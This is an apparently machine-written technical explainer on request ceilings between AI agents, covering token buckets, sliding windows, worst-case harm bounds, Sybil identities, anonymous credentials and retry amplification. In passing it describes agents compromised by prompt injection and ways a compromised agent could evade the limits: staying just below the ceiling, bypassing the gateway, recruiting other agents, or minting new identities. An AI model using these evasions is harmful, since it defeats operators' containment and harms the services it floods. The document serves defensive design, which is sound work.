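# Rate limits between autonomous agents: how per-pair and per-target request ceilings contain abuse and amplification

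## What request ceilings between agents are and how they count

A request ceiling, or rate limit, caps how many requests a program may send, or a service will accept, in a given period. Operators of web services use these limits to stop one customer from crowding out the rest. AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose their next step and that call tools, online services and other agents to finish a task. Request ceilings are now used between agents too, to limit how much harm or waste one faulty agent can cause before somebody notices.

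*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives trip planning as a typical case. The traveller gives one instruction to a personal agent, which then contacts the agents of hotel and train companies to arrange the journey. The traveller approves the task but not the individual calls, of which there may be dozens. Common protocols for such calls include the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic proposed in November 2024 for calls from agents to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which Google proposed in April 2025 for calls between agents. The survey lists denial of service, the flooding of a service until it can no longer answer anyone else, among the risks of this arrangement.

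An agent is compromised when someone other than its owner steers it. One common route is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page, document or message and the language model treats it as an instruction. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others through ordinary messages. An agent can also loop without any attacker, either because it repeats a call whose answer never meets its stopping condition or because it and another agent keep replying to each other. To guard against such loops, *POIROT* (2026), a system in which agents consult one another about which of them caused a failure, limits each agent to 8 calls to its language model. An agent that has not voted by then is ordered to vote at once. A ceiling works on both compromised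 and looping agents because it counts requests regardless of why they arrive, which also means it cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Detection time is the time between when an agent goes wrong and when it is cut off. It is often minutes or hours, because a monitoring system has to average traffic over some period before it raises an alert, and then a person has to find the responsible agent and revoke its credentials. If nobody set up an alert, the operator may not notice the problem until the bill arrives. A single call can take 20 milliseconds, so a program that sends such calls one after another makes 50 a second, 3,000 a minute and 180,000 an hour. An agent that consults its model before every call is much slower, but if it can run code, it can start a short script that makes the calls without consulting the model. Request ceilings limit how many calls one agent can make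 before it is cut off, though they don't shorten the detection time.

### Four ceilings

Suppose 20 agents share one service, which can handle 50 requests a second. Each agent normally sends 1 request a second, so ordinary traffic is 20 requests a second, or 40% of capacity. The operator sets two limits. No single agent may send the service more than 4 requests a second, except for a burst of up to 10 at once after a quiet spell. The service accepts at most 40 requests a second from all the agents together.

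The limit of 4 is a per-pair ceiling, because it applies to one named caller and one named target. The limit of 40 is a per-target ceiling, also called an inbound limit. Two further kinds follow the caller rather than the target:

| Ceiling | Calls that it counts | Harm that it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pair | agent 7 → the shared service | one caller floods one target, or a loop between two agents runs away |
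| Per-target | agents 1 to 20 → the shared service | total load exceeds capacity, whoever sends it |
| Per-caller | agent 7 → all its targets together | one caller spreads a flood thinly over many targets |
| New-contact | agent 7 → targets that it has not contacted recently | a compromised agent spreads instructions to strangers, or searches for victims |

None of the four makes the others unnecessary. If all 20 agents malfunctioned at once, each could send its permitted 4 requests a second, and the service, with a capacity of 50, would go down under 80 without any agent exceeding its per-pair ceiling. With only a per-target ceiling, one flooding agent could take most of the 40 places, and the service would turn away legitimate requests from the other 19. Google Cloud's *Rate limiting overview* gives both harms as reasons for limits: one client can exhaust a service's resources, and a spike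 from one client can hurt others. Operators were combining the two ceilings before agents existed, and the nginx web server's documentation, *Module ngx_http_limit_req_module*, includes an example that allows 1 request a second from each network address and 10 a second for the whole server.

An agent allowed 4 requests a second to each target can send 400 a second across 100 targets without exceeding any per-pair ceiling. Only a per-caller ceiling limits that total. The new-contact limit counts distinct targets rather than messages, so it can catch an agent that sends one poisoned message to each of 100 strangers, which adds only one to each per-pair count.

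### The token bucket

A common way to count requests is the token bucket, a counter that drops by one with each request and refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Its tokens are unrelated to the pieces of text, also called tokens, that a language model reads and writes. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026) proposes giving each agent its own bucket, whose size limits how many queries the agent can send in a burst.

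The procedure is short, as Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, sets it out. For each bucket the limiter stores two numbers, the units left and the time of the last refill. A new bucket starts full. When a request arrives, the limiter goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies the time since the last refill by the refill rate and adds the result to the units left.
2. If the total exceeds the size of the bucket, it cuts the total down to that size.
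3. If at least one unit is there, it subtracts one and lets the request through. If not, it refuses the request. (An expensive request may cost several units.)
4. It saves the new number of units and the current time.

With a refill rate of 4 a second and a bucket of 10, a badly behaved agent might fare like this:

| Time | Units after refill | Requests arriving | Accepted | Refused | Units left |
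|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 s | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 s | 10 (13, cut to 10) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The bucket also sets a firm upper bound on requests. It holds at most 10 units and gains at most 4 a second, so in *t* seconds the service accepts at most 10 + 4*t* requests from this agent. That makes 14 in one second, 250 in a minute and 14,410 in an hour, so the burst allowance matters much less over longer intervals. A healthy agent that sends 1 request a second never comes near the limit, because its bucket refills four times as fast as it empties. The bucket allows bursts because honest traffic is uneven too, a point that Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* makes about bucket size.

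### Fixed and sliding windows

A fixed window is simpler. The limiter counts requests in each clock minute and resets to zero when the minute ends. With a limit of 240 a minute, the same average of 4 a second, an agent can send 240 requests in the last second of one minute and another 240 in the first second of the next. The service then accepts 480 requests within two seconds, although the agent has stayed within its limit. Guan considers this doubling at the boundary the main weakness of the method.

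A sliding window (Guan calls it a rolling window) closes the gap. The limiter records the time of every request and counts those from the last 60 seconds, so it never admits more than 240 in any 60-second stretch. But all 240 may still arrive at the same instant, when the token bucket above would have let through only 10. Longer windows allow larger bursts at the same average rate. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft standard for announcing limits to callers, gives the example of 10,000 units per 1,000 seconds. The average is 10 a second, but a client could use them all at 1,000 a second. The draft suggests pairing the long window with a short one.

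The methods also differ in how much memory they need. Guan estimates that a token bucket or a fixed window takes 16 bytes per caller, while a sliding window with a limit of 100 requests takes 800. Per-pair ceilings magnify this difference because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. If 1,000 agents may all call one another, there are 999,000 ordered pairs, which require about 16 megabytes for buckets or 800 for sliding windows. Guan still prefers the sliding window for its precision. Cloudflare considered a leaky bucket, which works like a token bucket in reverse (requests fill it and it drains over time), but chose sliding windows. Its engineers found the bucket's two settings, rate and burst, hard to tune, and their database could not update the bucket atomically.

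### What to count, and where

Requests are the easiest unit to count, but they vary widely in the work they cause. The draft by Polli and colleagues defines two other units, bytes of content and simultaneous requests. Simultaneous requests matter when calls are slow. The average number of open calls equals the arrival rate times the average duration of a call, so 40 requests a second keep 4 calls open if each takes a tenth of a second, and 200 open if each takes 5 seconds. The request rate is the same in both cases, so a service can run out of connections while its callers stay under a rate ceiling.

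The work a language model does for a request depends mostly on the length of the text. Anthropic's *Rate limits* therefore sets separate ceilings per minute on requests, input tokens and output tokens. In the lowest of the standard tiers, one model has limits of 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute. A customer whose requests each carry 50,000 fresh input tokens would reach the token limit after 40 requests, which is 1% of the request limit. Money is the broadest unit, since it can cover models and tools together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the cost of a task by adding the price of the input and output tokens at every model step to the charge for every tool call. If an agent rereads its growing history at each step, each step costs more than the one before, so the cost of a loop can rise faster than the number of calls.

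The caller, the target, or a gateway that passes calls between them can keep the count. ByteByteGo, a commercial course on system design, warns against counting on the caller's side because malicious clients can forge requests and the operator may not control the client's software. The warning applies even more to compromised agents, because whoever controls the agent may be able to switch off a limit in its own code, though this doesn't apply to a limit in surrounding software that the agent can't reach. The target can reliably enforce per-pair and per-target ceilings, but it can count only the calls that reach it, not those the same caller sends elsewhere. Per-caller and new-contact limits therefore need a gateway, or some other point that all of an agent's calls must pass through, since calls that bypass it aren't counted.

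If the gateway runs as three copies and each keeps its own count, a ceiling of 4 requests a second becomes 12. Guan's design avoids this by keeping the count in one shared database. The database checks and updates the count in an indivisible operation, so two simultaneous requests cannot both take the last slot.

All of this assumes that the limiter can tell callers apart. In *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, the web standard that introduced a reply for excess requests, Nottingham and Fielding (2012) deliberately leave open how a server identifies users and counts requests. If the 20 agents in the example share one API key, the secret string that identifies a customer to a service, the service counts them as one caller making 20 requests a second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that agents sharing a key also share a token bucket. This keeps the group within the provider's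 limit, but one looping agent can then use up the tokens that the other 19 need.

### What happens above the ceiling

The limiter can refuse the request, delay it or drop it silently. The standard refusal on the web is status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which Nottingham and Fielding defined. It may include a Retry-After field that gives the caller a time to wait. In the example, an empty bucket gains a unit every quarter of a second, so a wait of one second would be more than enough. If many callers receive the same retry time, they all come back at the same moment, so Polli and colleagues suggest adding some random variation. They also distinguish a 429, which means that the caller has used up its own quota, from a 503, which means that the service is temporarily short of capacity. A 503 therefore fits better when a caller hits the per-target ceiling because of someone else's flood of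 requests.

Delaying excess requests is gentler than refusing them, and nginx does this by default, releasing them at the permitted rate. Delay suits a short burst, but an agent that keeps sending 10 requests a second against a ceiling of 4 builds up a backlog of 360 within a minute, and the last request in the queue waits a minute and a half. The queue therefore needs a maximum length, and the server should refuse any requests beyond it.

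A server should drop requests silently only in an emergency, because an honest caller can't tell a limit from a broken network and may well try again. Nottingham and Fielding permit a server under attack to close connections without sending a 429, since each 429 uses resources.

### Limits that are not rates

Three other safeguards are often used alongside rate ceilings but serve different purposes. A circuit breaker stops all calls to a target after repeated failures and tests it again later. It responds to failures rather than request volume, so a service that promptly answers every harmful request will never trip it.

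A hop limit is a number that travels with a request, falls by one each time the request is forwarded, and stops the chain at zero. Suppose agent A hands a task to B, B hands it to C, and C hands it back to A, with each round taking ten seconds. Each pair carries one request every ten seconds, far below a ceiling of 4 a second, so the loop could continue indefinitely under a rate ceiling alone. A hop limit of 5 stops it at the fifth step, provided that every agent on the way passes the number on honestly.

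A total budget caps the calls, model tokens or money that a task may use, no matter how slowly it uses them. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, allows each run of a task 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds. An agent stuck in a loop at one tool call a second would reach the limit of 400 in under seven minutes. With only the per-pair ceiling of 4 calls a second, the loop would continue and make 86,400 calls in a day. The rate ceiling is still needed because the budget alone would permit all 400 calls in the first second.

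Callers need to know whether they have hit a rate ceiling or spent their budget, because waiting a moment helps only with a rate ceiling. At Anthropic, a customer over its monthly spending cap receives the same 429 code as one who has sent requests too fast. The spending-cap reply includes no retry time, and automatic retries keep failing until the next month begins or the customer obtains a higher limit.

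## How much harm one compromised agent can do under a ceiling

The token bucket in the running example accepts at most 10 + 4*t* requests from one agent in *t* seconds. More generally, a bucket with refill rate *r* and burst allowance *b* accepts at most *b* + *rT* requests from a compromised agent in the time *T* before the compromise is detected.

This bound comes from network calculus, a theory of worst-case limits on traffic and delay in networks. Le Boudec and Thiran's *Network Calculus* proves that the bound holds over every interval, whenever it starts, so the operator doesn't need to know when the agent went wrong. The proof uses a leaky bucket, which gains one unit for each accepted request and drains at rate *r*. Of the units added between any two times *s* and *t*, at most *r*(*t* − *s*) have drained away by time *t*, and the rest are still in the bucket, which holds at most *b*.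 The number of accepted requests therefore can't exceed *b* + *r*(*t* − *s*). The book also proves the converse, that a caller whose traffic stays within the bound over every interval never has a request refused.

With a detection time of ten minutes, or 600 seconds, the example gives:

| Agent | Requests accepted in 600 seconds |
|---|---|
| Honest, sending 1 a second | 600 |
| Compromised, under the per-pair ceiling | 10 + 4 × 600 = 2,410 |
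| Compromised, sending 200 a second with no ceiling | 120,000 |

The ceiling cuts the number of requests the compromised agent gets through by a factor of about 50. The agent still gets four times as many through as an honest one, because the operator set the ceiling well above the honest rate to leave room for busy periods.

Nearly all of the 2,410 comes from *rT*. Halving either the rate or the detection time cuts the total to 1,210, while removing the burst allowance cuts it by only 10. The detection time is much harder to know in advance than the rate. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an agent can be fully compromised while the usual measures of system health look normal. A ceiling may make this worse, since 4 requests a second stand out less than 200. If nobody notices for a day, the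 agent gets 345,610 requests through, almost three times what the unlimited agent sent in ten minutes. Alerts on refused requests help against a crude attack, since an agent that keeps trying 200 a second is refused 196 times a second. But an attacker who knows the ceiling can stay just below it.

A second, slower bucket reduces the damage from late detection. Le Boudec and Thiran show that when several buckets check the same traffic, the lowest of their bounds applies for any length of time. Suppose the operator adds a bucket of 300 units that refills at 1.5 a second, and each request must pass both buckets. The limit over *T* seconds is now the smaller of 10 + 4*T* and 300 + 1.5*T*. The fast bucket sets the limit for just under two minutes and the slow one sets it after that, so the maximum total falls from 2,410 to 1,200 over ten minutes and from 14,410 to 5,700 over an hour. An honest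 agent that normally sends 1 a second can still send 4 a second for nearly two minutes after a quiet spell. The Internet's Integrated Services framework, which reserves network capacity for particular flows, describes traffic with a similar pair of limits.

### From requests to harm

If no request does more than *h* of harm, the total harm is at most *h*(*b* + *rT*). At one cent a request, the compromised agent costs at most $24.10 under the ceiling, compared with $1,200 without it. If each request returns one customer record, the attacker gets 2,410 records instead of 120,000. The ceiling contains the harm only if the target also limits what one request can do. If a search tool returns the whole customer table in one reply, limiting the number of requests gives almost no protection.

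Ceilings also help when the attacker needs many attempts to succeed once. Suppose the agent is guessing a fixed six-digit code, which has a million possible values. It has a 12% chance of finding the code in 120,000 different guesses and a 0.24% chance in 2,410.

The bound offers little protection when a single request can do irreversible harm. If one call deletes a database or sends a large payment, *h* is the whole loss, and even a ceiling of one request an hour would let that call through. The burst allowance in the example would let through ten such calls at once. Budzyn and colleagues recommend that a person authorise high-stakes actions, which is practical when such actions are few. The bound also excludes calls that a target makes to other agents in response to a request, which can multiply the harm.

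### Many callers and many targets

Per-pair ceilings add up, so an attacker can overload the service by compromising only some of its 20 callers. If *k* compromised callers send 4 requests a second and the rest send 1, the total is 4*k* + (20 − *k*), or 20 + 3*k*. Ten compromised callers bring the service exactly to its capacity of 50, and an eleventh takes the load to 53. Eleven is plausible if the agents run the same software and read the same poisoned document. Burst allowances add up too. If all 20 buckets are full, the callers can send 200 requests at once, which is four seconds of work for the service.

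Lower per-pair ceilings could prevent this only in a small group. With 20 callers, the operator would have to set each ceiling at 2.5 requests a second. With 1,000 callers, each ceiling would have to be one request every 20 seconds, far below what an honest agent needs. The per-target ceiling of 40 requests a second protects the service however many callers there are, but it starts to refuse requests when seven callers are compromised and the load reaches 41. With eleven compromised, the service refuses 13 requests a second, some of them probably from honest agents.

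Per-pair ceilings give a compromised agent a separate allowance for each target. An agent that can send 200 requests a second can therefore spread them over 50 targets, at 4 a second each, and the ceilings no longer reduce its total of 120,000 requests in ten minutes. Spreading the requests out helps prevent overload, but it makes no difference if the agent is stealing records or spending money. A per-caller ceiling of, say, 10 a second with a burst of 20 would hold the ten-minute total to 6,020, however many targets there were.

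### Uncounted paths and split counters

The calculations so far assume that every request passes through the counter, that each limit has a single counter, and that each request carries its caller's real name.

If the service accepts two protocols and keeps a separate count for each, an agent can send twice as many requests as the ceiling allows. If the agent can also reach the service by a path that isn't counted, such as a direct network connection that bypasses the gateway, the ceiling no longer limits its requests. An agent can also work through others. If agent 7 persuades the other 19 to send requests for it, the service may receive 76 requests a second while agent 7's own count stays at zero.

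If *N* copies of a gateway each keep their own bucket, the whole bound, including the burst, is multiplied by *N*, and up to *N*(*b* + *rT*) requests get through. With three copies, that is 30 requests at once and 7,230 in ten minutes. Automatic scaling makes this worse, because a flood can trigger new copies, each with a full bucket. A copy that keeps its counts only in memory also has full buckets after a restart.

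The shared count described in the previous section removes the problem but requires a database call for each request. The operator could instead always send each caller to the same copy, or give each of the three copies a third of the allowance. Splitting the allowance can hurt honest callers, because an agent whose connection stays on one copy would get only 1.33 requests a second and a burst of about 3.

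### Stolen and invented identities

An attacker can get around a per-pair ceiling by impersonating another agent. Budzyn and colleagues point out that attackers can steal and replay bearer tokens, which are secrets that work for whoever holds them. The attacker can then use the other agent's allowance as well as its own, and the other agent may have its own requests refused. Budzyn and colleagues recommend mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity with cryptographic keys, and certificates that expire quickly.

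In a system where agents must renew their certificates, revoking an agent's identity prevents renewal, but the agent's current certificate still works until it expires unless the target checks for revocation. If that certificate has an hour left when the operator revokes the identity, a detection time of ten minutes effectively becomes 70, and the bound rises from 2,410 to 16,810.

An attacker who can create new identities can send even more requests, because each identity comes with its own full bucket. With 1,000 new identities, it can send 10,000 requests at once, regardless of the refill rate. Even if a compromised agent registers only one new identity a minute for ten minutes and uses each at its full allowance, the ten new identities get 10,900 requests through in addition to the agent's own 2,410. The total grows roughly with the square of the detection time, because the agent keeps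 adding identities while the existing ones continue to send.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the first full statement of the problem. Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, was writing about peer-to-peer systems, which protect data by copying it to several supposedly independent computers. If one computer poses as many, the copies may all end up in the same place. He distinguishes an entity, which is an actual participant, from an identity, which is how that participant appears to others. With no central authority to vouch for newcomers, a participant can test an identity directly or accept the word of identities that it already trusts. Douceur proves two limits on each method:

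- An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass *ρ* tests, and so present *ρ* identities.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, one attacker can present any number of identities, since it can reuse its resources for each.
- If a newcomer needs *q* existing identities to vouch for it, *q* attackers working together can admit any number of false ones.
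- If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can gain one identity for every *q* honest participants. With 1,000 of them and *q* = 10, it gets 100.

One of his tests is a computational puzzle. The tester sends a random number, and the newcomer has to find other numbers that, when hashed together with it, give a result ending in a set number of zero bits. Finding them takes many attempts, but the tester can check them with a single hash. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to pass, so an attacker with 100 times that computing power can still pass as 100 participants and, at 4 requests a second each, send 400 requests a second.

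Douceur concludes that a large system can't rule out Sybil attacks without a logically central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. The authority may be implicit. For example, a system that identifies computers by their network addresses relies on the organisations that assign those addresses, and a change in how they assign them can weaken the system.

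Douceur's result matters less inside one company, where the operator issues all 20 identities, than on the open web. The systems he describes also depend on each identity being a different participant, while a rate limit can tolerate a few false identities if each costs the attacker more than the extra requests are worth.

### Charging the owner

The most direct way to contain an agent that creates extra identities is to count requests against the person or company responsible for it. Suppose the 20 agents belong to five owners, each with four agents and a shared ceiling of 8 requests a second. Ordinary traffic is 4 requests a second per owner. A hijacked agent that creates 100 more identities under its owner's account gets no extra allowance, because they all share the same ceiling. Even if all five owners' agents were hijacked, they could send only 40 requests a second in total, which is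 still within the service's capacity. But one hijacked agent can use up the shared allowance and leave none for its owner's other three agents.

The target has to know who the owner is. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets the operator of an agent platform sign its requests cryptographically, and Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) names OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business among the companies that do so. The signature identifies the platform but not the user behind the agent. If the target treats the platform as the owner, all the platform's users share one limit, and blocking the platform because of one attacker also blocks its honest users. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) raises this problem and rejects the fix of signing each user's identity too, because websites could then track individuals.

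Checking owners also takes a lot of work. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that, in practice, making sure everyone has only one certificate requires a manual or in-person process, and that the authority has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### Making new identities scarce

A simpler method is to make registration harder. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that a rate limit makes sense only if it depends on something an attacker can't easily copy, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account that takes some work to maintain. For bots, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) suggests requirements such as a registered company, a domain name or a $100 payment.

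A registration fee deters abuse more when targets detect the abuse quickly. If a target blocks a $100 identity after ten minutes, the attacker has paid about 4 cents for each of its 2,410 requests, which is probably too much for scraping web pages but not for stealing valuable records. If the identity goes unblocked for 30 days, it can send more than 10 million requests, at about a thousandth of a cent each. When registration is free and automatic, one party can create accounts in bulk, as happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

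The operator can also give new identities a small allowance and raise it as they behave well. This removes most of the gain from a sudden mass registration, though a patient attacker can register early and let the accounts age. Honest newcomers also have to wait for a larger allowance.

### Anonymous credentials with a limit

According to Cloudflare's 2026 post, a system for controlling access can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Researchers are trying to ease this trade-off with credentials that prove a caller is within its limit without revealing its identity.

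Privacy Pass, a protocol standardised by the Internet Engineering Task Force, does this with single-use tokens. In Cloudflare's version for agents, a user logs in to an agent platform, which allows each user, say, 100 tokens an hour. The user's software generates a random number for each token and disguises it, and an issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original. The software then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number. When the agent makes a request, the target checks that the signature is valid and that the number hasn't been used before. Nobody can forge a token or link it to the user who received it. The platform has a reason to enforce the limit, because an issuer can stop trusting a platform that it finds too generous.

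These tokens have practical drawbacks. Issuing each one with the common signature method takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. Nobody can cancel individual tokens after issue, so an attacker can still use its remaining tokens after the target notices the attack. The bound therefore has to include those tokens as well as the requests that got through before detection.

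Two newer designs replace the stack of tokens with one reusable credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes ARC, a credential that a client can show up to a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the showings. Cloudflare explains that the limit applies separately at each website that can check the credential, so ARC works like a per-pair allowance and does not cap a client's total requests across many targets. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies ACT, a credential that holds a hidden balance. With each request, the client proves that it has enough credit, and the server returns a new credential with a lower balance. The server can deduct more credit for suspicious requests, and it can cut a client off by not returning a credential. The client has to wait for each new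 credential before making its next request, which is awkward for agents that make many calls in parallel.

Cloudflare measured the processing time on the server for a limit of 1,000 uses:

| Method | Issuing for 1,000 uses | Checking one use |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use tokens (the faster type, issued in bulk) | 99 ms | 0.06 ms |
| ARC | 1.35 ms | 0.74 ms |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 1.79 ms |

Issuing the new credentials, ARC and ACT, takes far less computation than issuing single-use tokens, but if a client makes all 1,000 requests, the server spends about 0.16 seconds in total on single-use tokens, 0.74 on ARC and 1.8 on ACT. The service in the example can handle this load, since checking ACT credentials at 40 requests a second would take about 7% of one processor core.

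ARC is unlikely to become a standard. The IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on it in July 2026, according to the record for Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The group had found no attractive version that would protect privacy against quantum computers.

In PACT, a proposal from Mozilla, an organisation that knows a user has something scarce, such as a paid VPN subscription, issues an endorsement. The user's browser exchanges it for a credential that holds the user's rate limit at a website. An agent can carry its user's credential, in which case an attacker who hijacks the agent gets no more access than the user had. Alternatively, the agent's operator can issue endorsements itself. The credential shows only that one of the organisations the website trusts has vouched for the user, so the website has to give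 every newcomer the same starting allowance. In practice, that allowance has to suit the least strict of those organisations.

Rescorla and Barnes build on similar techniques for bots but normally let the site see which organisation vouched for a bot, so the site can set a different limit for each organisation. A bot can exchange an endorsement only once per site in a given period, which stops it from collecting many fresh credentials. They say their draft is early and has had no significant security analysis, and they list gaps that the cryptography doesn't close. A bot can still obtain many credentials if registration is cheap. Two bots that use different sites can pool their credentials, so that each can exceed its limit at the sites it uses. Anonymity also makes patterns of misuse harder to see, which may lengthen the detection time.

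## Loops, fan-out and retries

The bound *b* + *rT* does not count the calls the target makes to other agents in response. If each accepted request leads to 81 further calls, the 2,410 requests that a compromised agent gets through in ten minutes cause 195,210 more, which exceeds the 120,000 requests the agent could have sent directly with no ceiling. The number of calls that one request causes is its amplification factor. It can grow large without an attacker, because agents split tasks among other agents, retry failed calls and answer each other's replies.

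### Fan-out

Suppose an agent splits its task into three parts and hands each to another agent, which does the same. The first level has 3 calls, the second 9, the third 27 and the fourth 81. In general, a fan-out of *f* gives *f*ᵈ calls at level *d*.

The 81 calls come from 27 agents that make three calls each. If one such task starts every second and the last-level calls all go to the same service, that service receives 81 requests a second, above its capacity of 50. Yet no agent sends it more than 3 a second, so none reaches the per-pair ceiling of 4. A per-caller ceiling of 10 a second wouldn't help either. Only a per-target ceiling bounds this load, because it adds up requests that arrive by different paths.

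The service itself has to enforce the per-target ceiling. A gateway at the entrance to the system receives only one new task a second, which gives it no reason to refuse any. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* describes limiting only at the gateway as a common approach, and warns that an isolated limit can protect one component while shifting the overload to others.

A ceiling of 40 calls a second keeps the service running, but the service refuses about half of the calls, so a task that needs all 81 answers will almost never finish. Admitting only one task every 2.5 seconds would be better, because the service would then receive about 32 calls a second and every task could finish. A hop limit that stops the tree one level earlier also helps. It cuts the last level from 81 calls to 27, though the agents at that level must then do their work without help.

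### Retries

Programs repeat failed calls because many failures are brief. When several layers do this, their attempts multiply. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running large services, gives the example of an overloaded database with a backend, a frontend and a browser script above it. Each of the three layers makes up to four attempts at a call. Each attempt by the script can trigger four by the frontend, and each of those can trigger four by the backend, so one click can cause 64 attempts on the database. With *a* attempts at each of *d* layers, the worst case is *a*ᵈ attempts.

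Retries also multiply fan-out. If every agent in the tree above tried each of its three calls up to four times, and the service refused every request, one task could cause 12⁴, or 20,736, attempts at the last level.

A request ceiling can set this off, because a caller that retries automatically treats a refusal like any other failure. Google gives the example of a server that accepts 10,000 requests a second and refuses the rest. A frontend sends it 10,100 new requests a second and retries each refused request one second later. The server refuses 100 requests in the first second. It receives 10,200 in the next second and refuses 200, then receives 10,300 and refuses 300. The excess starts at 1% and keeps growing, although the number of new requests per second stays the same. Google acknowledges that the example is simplified.

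As attempts increase, the server does no more useful work, but it has to spend effort refusing them. Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the book, notes that refusing a simple lookup can take almost as much work as answering it, and that a server can become overloaded while spending most of its processor time on refusals.

In the running example, suppose a busy period raises each caller's needs from 1 request a second to 3, or 60 in total, and the service accepts 40 of them. If callers make up to three attempts, and the limiter refuses retries as often as first attempts, the service receives about 130 attempts a second and refuses 90. The per-pair ceiling accounts for some of these refusals, because each caller now sends 6.5 attempts a second. If a refusal takes a tenth of the work of an answer, the 90 refusals use 9 of the operator's 10 spare units of capacity. The retries gain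 the callers nothing as a group, because the service still answers 40 requests a second.

An overload may also outlast its cause. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will probably not stop the crashes, because few servers are healthy and each one that restarts is immediately flooded. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000. In the running example, if crashes cut the service's capacity from 50 to 5, a fixed per-target ceiling of 40 would still admit eight times what the service could handle. An operator therefore needs a way to lower the ceiling during a failure.

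### Making callers retry less

The usual first remedy is exponential backoff with jitter. The caller waits longer after each failure, for example about one second, then two, then four, and adds a random amount to each wait. Google recommends always randomising the delays because synchronised retries can return in growing waves.

Backoff works well when the overload is short, since the service may have recovered before the callers retry. In a long overload, it mostly postpones the load. New requests keep arriving, each can still cause up to three attempts, and after a while the service in the example again receives about 130 attempts a second.

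A retry budget does reduce the total number of attempts. Google allows up to three attempts per request, but a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. In a severe overload, the three-attempt limit alone would let traffic nearly triple, while the 10% budget would hold it to about 1.1 times its original level. In the running example, the budget would cut the 130 attempts a second to about 66. At other times it rarely blocks a retry, because few requests fail.

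AWS, Amazon's cloud business, builds a similar budget into the libraries its customers use to call its services. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the budget is a token bucket that loses units with each retry and regains them when requests succeed. If failures persist, the bucket empties and the client stops retrying, which AWS says helps large outages end sooner. Google also suggests a fixed budget for each process, such as 60 retries a minute. A fixed budget has to suit the number of callers, because 20 callers with 60 retries a minute each could send 20 retries a second, as much as all the ordinary traffic in the example.

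Limiting retries to one layer stops attempts from multiplying at each layer. In the database example, the worst case falls from 64 attempts to 4. Google and AWS disagree about which layer should retry. Google retries only at the layer directly above the one that refused, and that layer then passes up an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry". AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) suggests that services low in the stack retry at most once and leave further retries to the services above them. Google's choice probably suits agents better in most cases, because a retry from the top repeats every language-model call on the way down. But the agent at the top is more likely to know whether anyone still needs the result.

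A caller also needs a way to determine whether a retry could succeed. An immediate retry will probably reach a healthy copy of a service if only one copy is overloaded, but it just adds to the load if all of them are. At Google, requests carry a count of earlier attempts, and each server keeps a record of recent counts. If many of those counts are high, the other copies are probably refusing requests too, so the server tells callers not to retry.

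Telling callers to wait doesn't always prevent overload. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up telephone calls over the internet, lets an overloaded server answer with a 503 and a Retry-After time. Rosenberg (2008), in *Requirements for Management of Overload in the Session Initiation Protocol*, lists load amplification among the problems with this mechanism. Another is that a caller sends nothing during the wait and then resumes in full. Hilt (2011) concludes that the mechanism cannot prevent overload or congestion collapse, in which a network carries so much traffic that it completes hardly any useful work.

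### Client-side throttling

Retry budgets limit only repeated attempts. Google also has its clients hold back first attempts when a service is refusing many of them. Each client counts the requests that its application tried to make in the last two minutes and the requests that the service accepted. It then rejects each new request itself, without sending it, with this probability:

max(0, (requests − *K* × accepts) / (requests + 1))

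Apache Beam's *Source code for apache_beam.io.components.adaptive_throttler* implements the same formula for an open-source data-processing system. Google normally sets *K* to 2, so a client sends every request until the service has accepted fewer than half of them. The 1 in the denominator keeps the probability below 100%, so a client that has had no requests accepted still sends one occasionally and can detect when the service has recovered.

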